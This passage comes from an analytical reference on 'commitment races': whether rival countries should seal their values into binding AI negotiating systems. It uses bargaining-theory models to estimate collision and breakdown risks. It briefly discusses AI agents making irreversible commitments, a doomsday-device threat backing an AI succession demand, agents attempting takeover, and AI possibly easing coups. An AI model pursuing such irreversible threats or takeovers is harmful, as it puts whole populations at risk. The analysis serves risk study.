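Two sides can commit to incompatible demands even if they agree about what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler example in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Because each AI needs time to verify what the other has locked in, both can make this commitment before either sees that the other has done the same.

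Each AI could reduce the risk of a clash with an escape clause, demanding 60 per cent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But if only Norland's system has this clause, Sorland can demand 60 per cent and wait for Norland's demand to lapse. Norland may expect this and leave the clause out. The agenda gives this as a reason why AIs able to make conditional commitments might still choose unconditional ones.

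An adviser can start estimating r from the length of the delay. Suppose each country needs six months to verify the other's system, and Norland seals its own on 1 July. Norland won't yet have verified any system that Sorland sealed since 1 January, and Sorland won't have verified Norland's until the end of December. The blind period is therefore a year, twice the verification time. The table assumes a 20 per cent chance each year that Sorland seals a system.

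| Time each side needs to verify | Blind period | Chance that Sorland seals a system in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 4% |
| 6 months | 1 year | 20% |
| 2 years | 4 years | 59% |

Some of these cases wouldn't end in a collision. Sorland's system might have a flaw that lets its government back down, or Sorland might demand no more than 40 per cent. If there is an 80 per cent chance that Sorland's commitment holds and a 90 per cent chance that its demand is incompatible with Norland's, r is about 3, 14 or 43 per cent in the three rows.

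The yearly figure of 20 per cent is the least reliable number in this calculation, because Norland's own preparations may change it. If Sorland notices Norland building a system and hurries to finish its own, the chance might double to 40 per cent a year. With six months to verify, r would then be 29 per cent. An adviser who estimates Sorland's behaviour from years when Norland wasn't preparing a system will miss this increase.

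### When a commitment might not hold

Economists have found that unreliable commitments can make collisions harder to avoid, even though one side may be able to retreat. Vincent Crawford published the first formal model in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates it in a simpler form. Two sides each demand a share of a pie. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns whether it would lose nothing by backing down or more than the whole pie is worth. Each then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. A side that faces the larger loss always sticks.

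An example shows why neither side settles for half. Suppose each commitment has a 25 per cent chance of holding, Sorland demands 50 per cent of the total, and Norland considers demanding 60. If both back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of the remainder.

| Who can't back down | Chance | Norland's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 in 16 | 0 |
| Norland only | 3 in 16 | 60 |
| Sorland only | 3 in 16 | 50 |
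| Neither | 9 in 16 | 55 |

Norland averages 51.6 per cent, slightly more than the 50 it would get by asking for half. Sorland can reason the same way. If both demand 60, each averages 46.9, so both do worse than if they had asked for half. But if only one went back to demanding 50, it would do even worse, averaging 42.2.

Dutta proves that if commitments have less than an even chance of holding, every equilibrium of this game includes some risk of breakdown. If the chance is higher, a side that demands more than half will too often meet a rival that can't retreat, so the demand isn't worth making and both sides can settle on half. But however reliable commitments are, there is also an equilibrium in which the two sides make incompatible demands, and the chance of a breakdown is then the square of the chance that a commitment holds. If commitments have a 25 per cent chance of holding, the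 chance of a breakdown is about 6 per cent. If they have a 90 per cent chance, which is nearer to what Norland hopes for from a sealed AI system, it is 81 per cent.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker conclusion in a 2008 model. In it, a commitment holds with a fixed probability, whatever the side demands, and attempting one slightly reduces that side's payoff. Dutta reports that both sides then demand the entire pie. Each commitment holds or fails independently, so the chance of a breakdown is again the square of the chance that one holds, but this model has no equilibrium with moderate demands. Miettinen and Perea point out that the result concerns commitments that are made only before negotiations start and may fail.

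Dutta shows that the danger can disappear if commitments to greedier demands are less likely to work. He assumes that the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and that both sides learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. Suppose Norland demands 70 per cent, Sorland demands 60, and backing down would cost either of them 35 points. If Norland concedes, it gets the 40 that Sorland offered and nets 5. If Sorland concedes, it gets 30 and nets a loss of 5, so it sticks to its demand and Norland concedes. Because the more modest demand wins, each side has a reason to ask for less than the other until their demands are compatible. Dutta finds that when both sides face the same uncertain cost, disagreement never occurs in equilibrium.

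This describes some political promises fairly well. Two leaders who make public demands can often see from polls and rallies how much backing down would hurt each of them. A sealed AI system is more like Crawford's all-or-nothing case, because either somebody can alter it or nobody can, and a large demand doesn't make it easier to alter.

At the other extreme, some commitments almost never hold. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* describes the "red lines" that the Greek government drew in talks with its creditors in 2015. In May, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras said there was no chance of backing down on pensions and labour rules. In July, he signed a preliminary agreement that crossed almost all the lines, in return for an €86 billion rescue package. In Tatur's model, two sides with such weak commitments ask for slightly too much and then nearly always compromise. Stubborn speeches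 by Sorland's ministers therefore shouldn't lead an adviser to add much to r.

As commitments get weaker in Tatur's model, the compromise approaches the Nash solution. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, studies what happens as the penalty for breaking a commitment becomes very large, and arrives at the Kalai solution, which keeps the two sides' gains in a fixed proportion. So a country that tried to avoid incompatible demands by asking for what bargaining theory recommends would first have to choose a model.

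### When each deal sets a precedent

Two parties that bargain repeatedly have a better reason to be moderate. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) starts with a single round, in which each of two players either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to a share of a pie. If both stay flexible, they divide the pie according to a status quo, such as an equal split. If they make incompatible commitments, they destroy the pie.

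When bargaining lasts one round, any player who commits demands the whole pie. Committing to half is pointless when the status quo already offers half, because staying flexible brings at least as much and carries no penalty. Once both players know this, a commitment can succeed only against a flexible opponent, who will give up the whole pie as readily as 60 per cent of it.

This leaves three equilibria. In two of them, one player commits and takes everything while the other stays flexible. In the third, both choose at random whether to commit. Suppose each player values the pie in proportion to its share and committing costs 1 per cent of the pie. In the third equilibrium, each player then commits with a probability of 98 per cent, so both commit and destroy the pie 96 per cent of the time. A lower cost makes this outcome more likely, since at a cost of 5 per cent they would destroy the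 pie 81 per cent of the time.

Pei then lets the players bargain over a new pie in every period, with each division becoming the status quo for the next. If they clash, the old status quo survives, which gives each player a reason to commit to demanding half. If Sorland demands everything and Norland is flexible, Norland gets none of this year's pie and enters later bargaining with a status quo of nothing. If Norland has committed to half, the countries clash and lose this year's pie, but Norland keeps its old status quo. Because Sorland expects this commitment, it gains little by demanding everything.

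Neither player can commit to half every time. If Sorland always did, Norland would stay flexible to save the cost, and Sorland would then be tempted to demand everything. So each player chooses at random among the three options. If a commitment costs 1 per cent and next period's payoffs count for 95 per cent as much as this period's, Pei's equations imply that a player commits to half about 95 per cent of the time, stays flexible about 5 per cent, and demands everything about 0.1 per cent. Their demands clash in about 0.2 per cent of periods, compared with 96 per cent in the single round.

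Pei shows that these equilibria exist, but others exist too, so precedent makes moderation possible without guaranteeing it. Precedent also helps only while the sides have later rounds whose outcomes they want to protect. If Norland and Sorland settled one asteroid belt at a time, their situation would resemble Pei's repeated game. A sealed system that permanently claims 60 per cent of everything returns them to the single-round game.

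When every party has to agree, adding parties makes collisions more likely. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) shows that unanimity always allows an equilibrium in which each party makes the largest demand that could succeed if everyone else's commitment failed. If each commitment has an even chance of holding, three parties reach agreement 50 per cent of the time in any round, and five parties only 19 per cent of the time. The problem disappears when a deal needs the consent of all but one, because parties with modest demands can be included with smaller concessions and the greediest party risks exclusion. Norland would therefore face a higher r in a treaty that any signatory could block.

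### Evidence from people and language models

Laboratory results are more reassuring than the theory. In the Jena experiment, Chlaß and Miettinen found almost no breakdowns in the late rounds, even when both players committed without seeing each other's choice. However, an even split of the money was an obvious target for both sides, which may have made agreement easier.

The experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong on penalties for backing down also varied whether responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own. Knowing about it made no difference to how they committed. This is a reason for caution about relying on verification, because if governments behaved the same way, faster inspection would shorten the blind period without preventing many collisions.

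Norland and Sorland might leave the bargaining to AI systems, which may not behave like students. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether language models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, first in chat conversations and then in negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. Its agenda gives no breakdown rates. In the experience of the Center's researchers, current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, which are ways of making a failed negotiation less harmful for everyone without changing what each side demands.

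Norland could run a similar test on its own negotiating system before sealing it. The system would bargain many times against copies of itself and against rival models, with each side choosing a binding demand before seeing the other's. The share of games that end in incompatible demands would be a rough estimate of how often this happens when both sides commit blind. To estimate the overall chance, Norland would then have to multiply that share by the chance that Sorland commits during the blind period.

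### How much a breakdown would leave

The breakdown payoff, b, depends on how long the deadlock lasts. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models incompatible commitments that wear off at random, with the sides agreeing once one of them is free. Suppose both demand 60 per cent, each commitment has a 10 per cent chance per year of wearing off, and the freed side accepts 40. Each side gets half the pie on average, but only after a delay. If it discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, the deadlock is worth 50 × 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 40 per cent of the pie. If the chance of wearing off is only 1 per cent a year, the deadlock is worth 14 per cent. The reliable seal that makes Norland's commitment credible therefore also lowers b, because it prolongs the deadlock.

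It also depends on what each side has threatened to do. In another example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents negotiate over the values of an AI system that will succeed them. One demands half the say, and the other demands 80 per cent, backed by a doomsday device. If the negotiation fails, both lose everything, whereas without the device both would have attempted a takeover. The first agent's restraint doesn't help it, because its rival chose the threat. Norland likewise can't set b by being reasonable, so it needs to find out what Sorland's system would do if its demand were refused.

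Averaging over several possible outcomes is safer than guessing one. Suppose that a collision has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a long delay, worth 30 points to Norland, a 30 per cent chance of both countries grabbing what they can and spending most of it on guarding it, worth 10, and a 10 per cent chance of war, worth −100. The average is 11 points, close to the 10 used so far. If the chance of war is 20 per cent and the chance of delay is 50 per cent, the average falls to −2. A b of 0.1 can therefore include a small chance of something much worse, and an adviser should report that chance separately.

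For Norland, an r of about 15 per cent and a b of about 0.1 are reasonable working figures. The figure for r assumes six months to verify and no race. r could be as low as 3 per cent or above 40 per cent. Plausible values of b run from 0.4, if the commitments wear off fairly quickly, to well below zero, if either side has prepared for war.

### What raises the collision chance, and how to spot it

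Slow verification lengthens the blind period. Norland can measure how long verification takes by building a harmless test system, inviting Sorland's engineers to establish what it would demand, and timing them. If they need a year, or still have doubts when they finish, Norland should base its estimate on a year or more, not on the date it plans to announce the real system. Verification will also be slow if it relies on inspection methods that nobody has tried on a system that large.

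Secrecy has a similar effect, since inspectors can't start work on a system they don't know about. A hidden commitment wins no concessions, but a government may still hide a half-built system because a rival who learns of it may sabotage it or rush to finish one of its own. Norland might detect a hidden system in Sorland from large purchases of computing hardware with no stated purpose, researchers who suddenly stop publishing, or cancelled visits. Another warning sign is that Sorland stops asking questions or turns down an invitation to inspect Norland's system. It may want to avoid learning of a demand it would then feel pressure to accept, in which case the blind period won't end on its own.

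If both sides commit, their demands are more likely to be incompatible when they hold different standards of fairness. An adviser can check for this by asking what share each side thinks it deserves and adding the two figures. In the metal example they came to 117 per cent. Each side's reasons matter as much as the total. If Norland argues from population and Sorland from what it has already spent on spaceflight, their claims may add up to 100 per cent today but not once those numbers change. If officials on both sides call their own share obvious and have never worked out what the other side's method would give them, they probably haven't noticed that there is anything to disagree about.

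## Combine the estimates and predict whether rivals will commit

Norland now has estimates of d, q, r and b, but it can't act on them alone, because Sorland is making the same calculation about Norland. The game below, made up for this reference, combines the two calculations and uses round numbers so that the thresholds are easy to check.

### The game

Each country either commits or waits. If both wait, each gets its baseline share, s. If only one commits, the other gives way. The committer gets a share d, which is worth q × d to it, and the other country keeps 1 − d at full value. If both commit, each gets b. All payoffs are measured by what a share would be worth to a country that had finished reflecting.

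The table gives Norland's payoffs when s is 0.5, d is 0.7 and b is 0. Sorland's payoffs follow the same pattern, but use its own value of q.

| | Sorland waits | Sorland commits |
|---|---|---|
| Norland waits | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Norland commits | 0.7 × q | 0 |

The evidence on concessions supports a d below 0.7. A higher d favours committing, so a country that shouldn't commit at 0.7 shouldn't commit at 0.6 either.

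### Committing for gain

Suppose Norland is sure that Sorland will wait. Committing is then worthwhile if q × d is more than s, so q must exceed s/d, or 0.71. If Norland's q is 0.8, a successful commitment is worth 0.56, which is more than s. If its q is 0.6, the commitment is worth only 0.42, which leaves Norland worse off than before even though it has gained a fifth of the solar system from Sorland.

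A country can't get more than the whole, so d can't exceed 1 and the threshold can't fall below s. A country that expects half from ordinary talks should therefore never commit for gain if its q is below 0.5, however weak its rival. For any given d, a country with a poor bargaining position has a lower threshold. A country that expects 30 per cent from talks and could get 50 by committing gains if its q is above 0.6.

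Norland can't be sure that Sorland will wait, so its decision also depends on the collision chance, r. With q at 0.9, Norland gains 0.13 by committing if Sorland waits (0.63 instead of 0.5) and loses 0.3 if Sorland has already committed unseen (0 instead of 0.3). Committing is therefore worthwhile only if r is below 30 per cent. If a breakdown would mean war, with b at −1, the possible loss rises to 1.3 and r has to be below 9 per cent.

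When both countries have a q of 0.9, they are playing Chicken. In two of the equilibria, one country commits and gets 0.63 while the other waits and gets 0.3. In the third, each country commits with a probability of 0.30, so both commit 9 per cent of the time. Each then expects 0.44, less than the 0.5 each would get if both waited.

Kokotajlo describes a commitment race as a collective action problem. Each party gains by committing sooner than they would all choose if they could coordinate. In this example, each country loses about an eighth of what it could have had because they fail to coordinate.

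A game with three equilibria doesn't let an adviser predict much. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) gives conditions under which players' uncertainty about each other's payoffs leaves only one equilibrium. The same can happen here. Suppose each country knows its own q but thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The only equilibrium is then for each country to commit if its q is above 0.81 and otherwise wait. Each commits about 19 per cent of the time, and both commit in 3 to 4 per cent of cases. The threshold is higher than 0.71 because each country allows for the chance that the other will also commit.

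The adviser's task is therefore to find out how highly Sorland rates its present values. If each country already knew the other's q to within a few points, there would again be three equilibria, and the adviser would have to rely on custom, such as which country has usually deferred to the other.

### Firms that build before they know the market

Economists have studied a similar choice by firms. A firm that builds a factory early can discourage a rival from producing much, but it has to choose the factory's size before it knows what the market will be like. Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, describes a 1992 model by Barbara Spencer and James Brander in which a firm that invests early can't adjust its capacity later. When demand and costs are linear, the firm does better by leading unless demand is too uncertain, in which case it gives up its chance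 to lead and waits.

A simplified version of one of Ruble's examples, with uncertain costs instead of uncertain demand, shows when committing early is more profitable than waiting. Two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their total output. Capacity costs 0.5 per unit today. Later it may cost more or less, with equal probability, averaging 0.5. The table gives the first firm's expected profit, multiplied by 1,000.

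| Later cost of capacity | It builds today and its rival waits | Both wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 31.3 | 27.8 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 31.3 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 31.3 | 32.2 |

A firm that waits can build a lot if capacity is cheap and little if it is expensive, so it profits from the variation. With no uncertainty, leading is worth 12.5 per cent more than waiting, but waiting is worth more once the cost can move by about 0.18 in either direction. Norland's threshold works in the same way. A d of 0.7 is worth 40 per cent more than an s of 0.5, and Norland should give up that advantage if reflection would improve the use of its share by more than 40 per cent, that is, if q is below 0.71.

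The parallel supports the threshold for q but has little bearing on r, because two firms that both build too much can still sell their output at low prices, while two sealed systems with incompatible demands may leave nothing to share.

In other models of competing firms, more uncertainty doesn't always favour waiting. Mason and Weeds (2005), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, studied two firms considering an irreversible investment, where the first to invest gains an advantage and each firm's investment affects the other. If each firm benefits when the other invests too, greater uncertainty can raise the value of leading more than the value of following. The leader then has to move sooner to avoid losing its place. For Norland, the effect depends on the source of the uncertainty. Doubts about its own values lower q and favour waiting. If it is unsure how much metal the asteroids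 contain, the possibility of a huge find might make first place more attractive without affecting q.

*Inflexible Repositioning* models two firms that choose positions in a market and may move later. When uncertainty is large enough, one firm commits never to move and the other stays flexible. This commitment can benefit both firms. Norland's game rules that out by assumption, because the waiting party loses whatever share the committer gains. The assumption would be wrong if Norland fixed its aims on the inner planets and Sorland, knowing those aims would never change, built up its industry around the outer planets without fear of a clash.

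### Committing from fear

Suppose that Norland's q is 0.6. If the countries choose without seeing each other's choice, Norland should wait whatever Sorland does, since 0.5 is better than 0.42 and 0.3 is better than 0. Norland may still commit, even though it would gain nothing by doing so.

The reason is that being second is worse than being first. If Norland publicly seals its system now and Sorland gives way, Norland gets 0.42. If Norland waits and Sorland commits, Norland gets 0.3. Norland should therefore expect to do better by committing first if it thinks Sorland is more than 40 per cent likely to commit, because waiting is then worth less than 0.42 on average. In general, being first is better than being second if q × d > 1 − d, which means q > (1 − d)/d. When d is 0.7, q must exceed 0.43, well below the 0.71 needed to commit for gain.

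Both thresholds depend on d, and the second one is much more sensitive to it.

| Committed share (d) | Committing for gain needs a q above | Avoiding second place needs a q above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

When d is 0.9, a country would rather lose most of its share's value than come second, because second place would leave it with a tenth. A technology that makes commitments more powerful therefore increases the fear of coming second faster than the temptation to commit first. But if most rivals concede only a few points to a committed opponent, a country that isn't sure of its values has little reason to fear coming second.

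Thomas Hobbes distinguished the two motives in *Leviathan*, writing that competition makes men invade for gain and distrust makes them invade for safety (quoted in Baliga 2023, *Mutual Fear and Conflict*). *Unique Equilibria in Conflict Games with Incomplete Information* formalizes the distinction in a game where each player chooses between a hawkish and a dovish act. An opportunistic type does best by choosing the opposite of the other player's act, while a coordination type does best by matching it. Norland is an opportunistic type when q is 0.9. When q is 0.6, it resembles a coordination type, except that it wants to commit before Sorland does and would regret having committed at the same moment.

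An adviser needs to know whether Sorland is acting from fear or looking for an easy gain, because the same message affects the two motives in opposite ways. If Norland announces that it will wait ten years and proves it, a fearful Sorland can relax, but an opportunistic one learns that it won't face a collision. The adviser can look at how Sorland reacted to earlier reassurances. If it slowed its work on a system after Norland opened a laboratory to inspectors, fear is the more likely motive. If it sped up, Norland should stop volunteering information about its own restraint.

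### How a few committed rivals can start a race

Fear can spread from a small number of countries to the rest. Suppose Norland and Sorland each believe that the other belongs to one of these groups, in these proportions:

| Present values (q) | Share of countries | Commits first if it thinks the rival's chance of committing next is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 40% |

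Countries in the first group commit because they gain by it. Those in the second would lose by committing against a rival that waits, but so little (0.49 instead of 0.5) that a 10 per cent chance of meeting a country from the first group is enough to make them pre-empt. Half of all countries are then ready to commit, which makes the chance of meeting one high enough that the third group pre-empts as well. If only 4 per cent of countries were in the first group, and the other 6 per cent were in the third, no country outside the first group would commit.

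Baliga and Sjöström associate this kind of escalation with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will go after a hare if he doubts that the other will stay. A player who expects aggression responds with aggression in a stag hunt but backs down in Chicken. Norland's situation can be like either game, depending on q and on whether it can act before Sorland does.

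The example assumes that a country which pre-empts is certain to be first. If there is a 15 per cent chance that Sorland has already committed unseen, Norland risks causing a breakdown by pre-empting when it would have preferred to concede. The 5 per cent in the table then becomes 31 per cent, and the 40 per cent becomes 66 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of meeting a country in the first group is no longer enough to make any country pre-empt. Slow verification makes a collision more likely among countries that commit, but it also gives frightened countries a reason to hold back. Norland shouldn't rely on this restraint, because a frightened government may not consider whether its rival has already committed.

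### A rival that sees no cost

Now suppose the two countries differ. Norland has a q of 0.6, while Sorland is certain of its values and has a q of 1. If they choose at the same time, Norland will wait. Sorland can work this out, so it commits without fear of a collision and gets 0.7. Norland gets the remaining 0.3, but would have got 0.42 by moving first.

This case is the strongest challenge to the advice to keep reflecting, because Norland loses by being honest about doubts that Sorland knows it has. But if Norland pre-empts Sorland, it gains 0.12 while Sorland loses 0.4, which reduces their combined total from 1 to 0.72. Both might do better if Norland promised to hand over some of its share if Sorland holds off committing, provided they could trust each other to keep the agreement.

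*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a February 2026 essay, is about the most dangerous rivals of this kind. It defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Fanatics resist further reflection and try to lock in their present values. The essay also suggests that their threats are more credible than their promises, since someone who believes his opponents deserve to suffer is more likely to want to harm them than to help them.

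In Norland's game this affects both columns of the table. A fanatical Sorland could easily convince Norland that it will refuse anything below 70 per cent, but would find it much harder to convince Norland that it will wait. The essay gives the example of Finland in 1939, which couldn't trust the Soviet Union to stop at the territory it was demanding, and went to war. Norland could face the same difficulty even if Sorland's government were sincere.

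Committing first could be Norland's worst choice against a true fanatic, even if it seems necessary. It works only if the rival would rather take 0.3 than fight. Some fanatics treat any compromise as a betrayal, and some welcome war. If Sorland rates a breakdown at more than 0.3, perhaps because it expects to be rewarded in heaven, it will commit whether or not Norland has. Norland then gets 0 if it commits and 0.3 if it concedes. The adviser should therefore find out whether a rival that is certain of its values would still rather take 0.3 than fight.

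Certainty alone doesn't make a rival fanatical. The essay contrasts fanatics with Martin Luther King Jr., who had strong convictions but stayed open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and rejected violence. A country with a similar character might report a q close to 1 and still prefer an agreed division, because it thinks taking 70 per cent from an equal is wrong. The model would wrongly predict that this country commits, because it assumes that countries care only about the size of their share and not about how they get it.

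One guide to how likely Norland is to face a fanatical rival is the essay's estimate that between 500 million and a billion people, or 6 to 12 per cent of humanity, hold fanatical views. This estimate is very rough and relies mostly on surveys about support for ideological violence, in which people may exaggerate or conceal their opinions. For a contest between governments, the number of fanatical states is more useful. The essay counts only three authoritarian states as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), and they produce about 0.5 per cent of the world's output.

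Such states may also fall behind, because dogmatism slows their science and intolerance makes it hard for them to build alliances. Nazi Germany drove out many Jewish scientists, some of whom then worked for its enemies. But the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons despite its ideology, by keeping that ideology out of some fields and by stealing designs. A fanatical group could also seize a capable state in a coup, and the essay argues that AI might make coups easier. Even if Norland sees only moderate governments today, it should allow for a change of government in Sorland during a ten-year wait.

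Sorland's decision will depend on the q it believes, which may be far from the true value. Suppose both countries believe that their q is 1 when it is really 0.6. In the equilibrium where each chooses at random, each commits 40 per cent of the time, and they collide in 16 per cent of cases. Each expects a payoff of 0.42, but by the standards it would hold after reflection, its expected payoff is only 0.35.

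Kokotajlo gives a mild example of this sort of mistake in *The Commitment Races problem*. When he first learned about updateless decision theory, he resolved to follow it from then on. He later wrote that he was glad he hadn't been able to commit to anything at the time.

With a fanatic, the belief might even be correct. The essay argues that many fanatics reject the idea that learning more should change their convictions, and might still endorse them after ideal reflection. If so, a q of 1 accurately describes what they lose by committing. Most of the harm from their commitment would fall on other people, and q doesn't measure that harm.

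### What reflecting together could add

In the game so far, two countries that both wait get 0.5 each, the same division they would have agreed on at the start. This assumption may be too pessimistic, because reflection raised each side's payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 in the orange example.

If both countries have a q of 0.9, a lone committer gets 0.63. Waiting matches this if joint reflection raises each side's payoff from 0.5 to 0.63, a gain of 26 per cent. With any larger gain, neither country has a reason to commit if its rival waits. If the gain is above 40 per cent, even a country certain of its values has no such reason.

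Norland and Sorland wouldn't have to differ much for this to happen. Suppose there are two resources, metal and living space. Norland gives metal a weight of 0.63 and space 0.37, and Sorland does the reverse. If Norland takes all the metal and Sorland all the space, each gets 0.63. If there is an even chance that the two countries turn out to want the same things, the weights in the other half of cases need to be about 0.76 and 0.24 for the average to remain 0.63. London and Mohseni's theorem shows only that the expected gain is positive, so the adviser has to estimate its size.

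The gain also makes a country that fears its rival will commit less likely to pre-empt. If mutual waiting is worth 0.63 and Norland's q is 0.6, Norland would pre-empt only if it thought Sorland was more than 64 per cent likely to commit, up from 40 per cent. It would still pre-empt at 70 per cent, because it gets the gain only if Sorland also keeps its values open, or at least remains willing to exchange metal for space.

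That condition fails with some rivals. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* borrows an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse in which people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom agree to create a society that is both blissful and wise. The essay points out that no such arrangement could have satisfied both the Nazis and the Jews they wanted to eliminate. If Sorland wants Norland's way of life to disappear, learning more about each other's aims won't reveal a good trade and might make both sides more afraid.

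An adviser who includes the gain from joint reflection should keep it separate from q, because counting the same discovery in both estimates makes the case for waiting look stronger than it is. A better use for a given quantity of metal should count toward q, and a better division of metal and space between the countries should count toward the payoff for mutual waiting.

### What the working figures predict

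The round numbers favoured commitment. The next table instead uses the earlier estimates for Norland of d = 0.6, q = 0.7, r = 15 per cent and b = 0.1. Its last two rows add the 74 per cent chance that Sorland gives way to a demand for 60 per cent, taken from the example of a rival that might refuse.

| What Norland expects | Worth of committing | Worth of waiting | Committing pays only if q is above |
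|---|---|---|---|
| Sorland waits, unless it has already committed unseen | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Sorland is certain to commit if Norland waits | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Sorland waits, but might refuse a demand | 0.30 | 0.49 | Never |
| Sorland is certain to commit, but might refuse a demand | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

Norland should wait in every row, but in the second row this depends on the estimate of q, which could easily be wrong. The plausible range for q was 0.45 to 0.9. If q were 0.8, and Norland were sure both that Sorland would commit and that Sorland would yield if Norland committed first, then Norland should commit first. Few governments will ever have good grounds for being sure of both. If Sorland is determined enough to commit next, it is probably also less likely to yield than the average rival.

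If Sorland resembles Norland and uses the same figures, it will wait too. The adviser should predict a commitment only if Sorland has unusual confidence in its values, expects much larger concessions than the evidence supports, or believes that Norland is about to move. The last is the easiest for Norland to cause by accident, for instance by buying the hardware for a sealed system as a precaution.

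### What the model leaves out

Each country decides only once in the game, so the game leaves out the effect of precedent. It also allows only two choices, although Norland could bind a share without fixing its values, or fix some values and leave others open.

This calculation treats d and q as independent, but they probably aren't. The values that give the most leverage, such as devotion to a single enormous project, are also the ones a country is most likely to regret. An adviser who takes d from an uncompromising system and q from a broad, tolerant one is evaluating a system that nobody can build.

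The figures would also change with more rivals. If Norland faced five countries that each had a 10 per cent chance of committing, the chance that at least one would commit would be 41 per cent. In the two-country game, that would be just enough to make Norland pre-empt if its q were 0.6, though one committer among five might take less from Norland than Sorland would.

The payoffs also exclude everyone but the two countries. If Norland's settlements turned out to be full of suffering animals, that suffering would affect the payoffs only to the extent that a reflective Norland would care about it.

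The most important omission may be that q changes over time. As Norland reflects, its values should get closer to those it will end up with, so it gives up less by fixing them. A country that starts with q at 0.6 might reach 0.75 after five years, and with d at 0.7 it could then gain by committing while its rival was still waiting. Two countries with no reason to race today could therefore develop one by reflecting well, unless they first agree on a division or find enough worth trading to make a larger share unattractive.

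## Compare the trade with commitments that bind less

Besides sealing its values or doing nothing, Norland could bind itself to a share and leave its values open, or agree on a division with Sorland before either of them commits. The table compares these choices using the earlier working figures, including the 15 per cent chance of a collision. It assumes that binding only a demand could win 58 per cent. In the last column, Sorland gives way about three-quarters of the time.

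| What Norland does | Worth if Sorland yields to any demand it sees | Worth if Sorland might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Seals its values and demands 60 per cent | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Binds only a demand for 58 per cent | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Waits | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Agrees on an equal split that both countries keep | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Sealing the values does worst in both columns. It carries the same risk of breakdown as the bare demand and gains only two more percentage points, so it beats the bare demand only if q is above 58/60, or about 0.97. The equal split does well in both columns, but only because the table assumes that both countries keep to it.

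### Agreeing on shares before anyone knows who will win

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) is about deals that two parties can make only while neither knows the outcome. Insurance works this way, since nobody will insure a house against lightning after it has been struck. The main example is a deal between the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would rapidly speed up AI research. Suppose each country has an even chance of gaining a large enough lead to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

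Forethought assumes that both powers have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. On this scale 10,000 units score 4 and 1 unit scores 0, so the gamble scores 2 on average, the same as a sure 100 units. Each power should therefore give up the gamble for anything above 100 units, and the agreement offers it fifty times as much.

After giving each power its 100 units, they would have 9,800 left to divide. If the first power wins with probability p, this surplus is

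10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

| Chance that the stronger power wins | Least it would accept | Least the weaker would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both powers prefer an equal split to the gamble only when each one's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent.

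The expected surplus shrinks if the two powers wait. If the odds are even today and next year's news will make one power or the other a 90 per cent favourite, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016. If one power is already a 90 per cent favourite and its chance is equally likely to move to 81 or 99 per cent, the surplus will fall from 6,016 to an average of about 4,570. The favourite may still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker power can offer it a larger share of today's surplus to settle now.

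This result depends on how the parties value resources. If Norland values them in proportion to the amount, as the earlier calculations assumed, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units to it and the agreement only 5,000, so it would have no reason to insure itself. A country that mainly wants a decent life for its citizens is closer to the logarithmic case than one that wants as many settlements as possible. But the gamble always leaves somebody with the whole prize, whereas two incompatible commitments could destroy most of it, so even a Norland with proportional values should give up some resources to avoid that risk.

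An agreement on shares gives Norland no more than its baseline of 50 per cent, but it can remove the reason to commit out of fear. Suppose Norland expects Sorland to commit and leave it with 40 per cent, while committing to its own values first would be worth 42. If a broken agreement would also leave Norland with 40, signing is better as long as the agreement has more than a 20 per cent chance of holding. If Norland would lower its guard after signing, so that a betrayal left it with 10, the agreement would need more than an 80 per cent chance of holding.

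No court can enforce such a deal between countries, and a country that becomes sure it could take everything gains by breaking its word. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step, so that no single breach is decisive and each can retaliate against small ones. They could also install AI systems that enforce the terms even against the governments that built them, or build a joint enforcer. All of these require each side to monitor the other, but a decisive technology may be easy to develop in secret. Forethought considers deals between major powers the most promising of the early agreements it examines, and the hardest to achieve.

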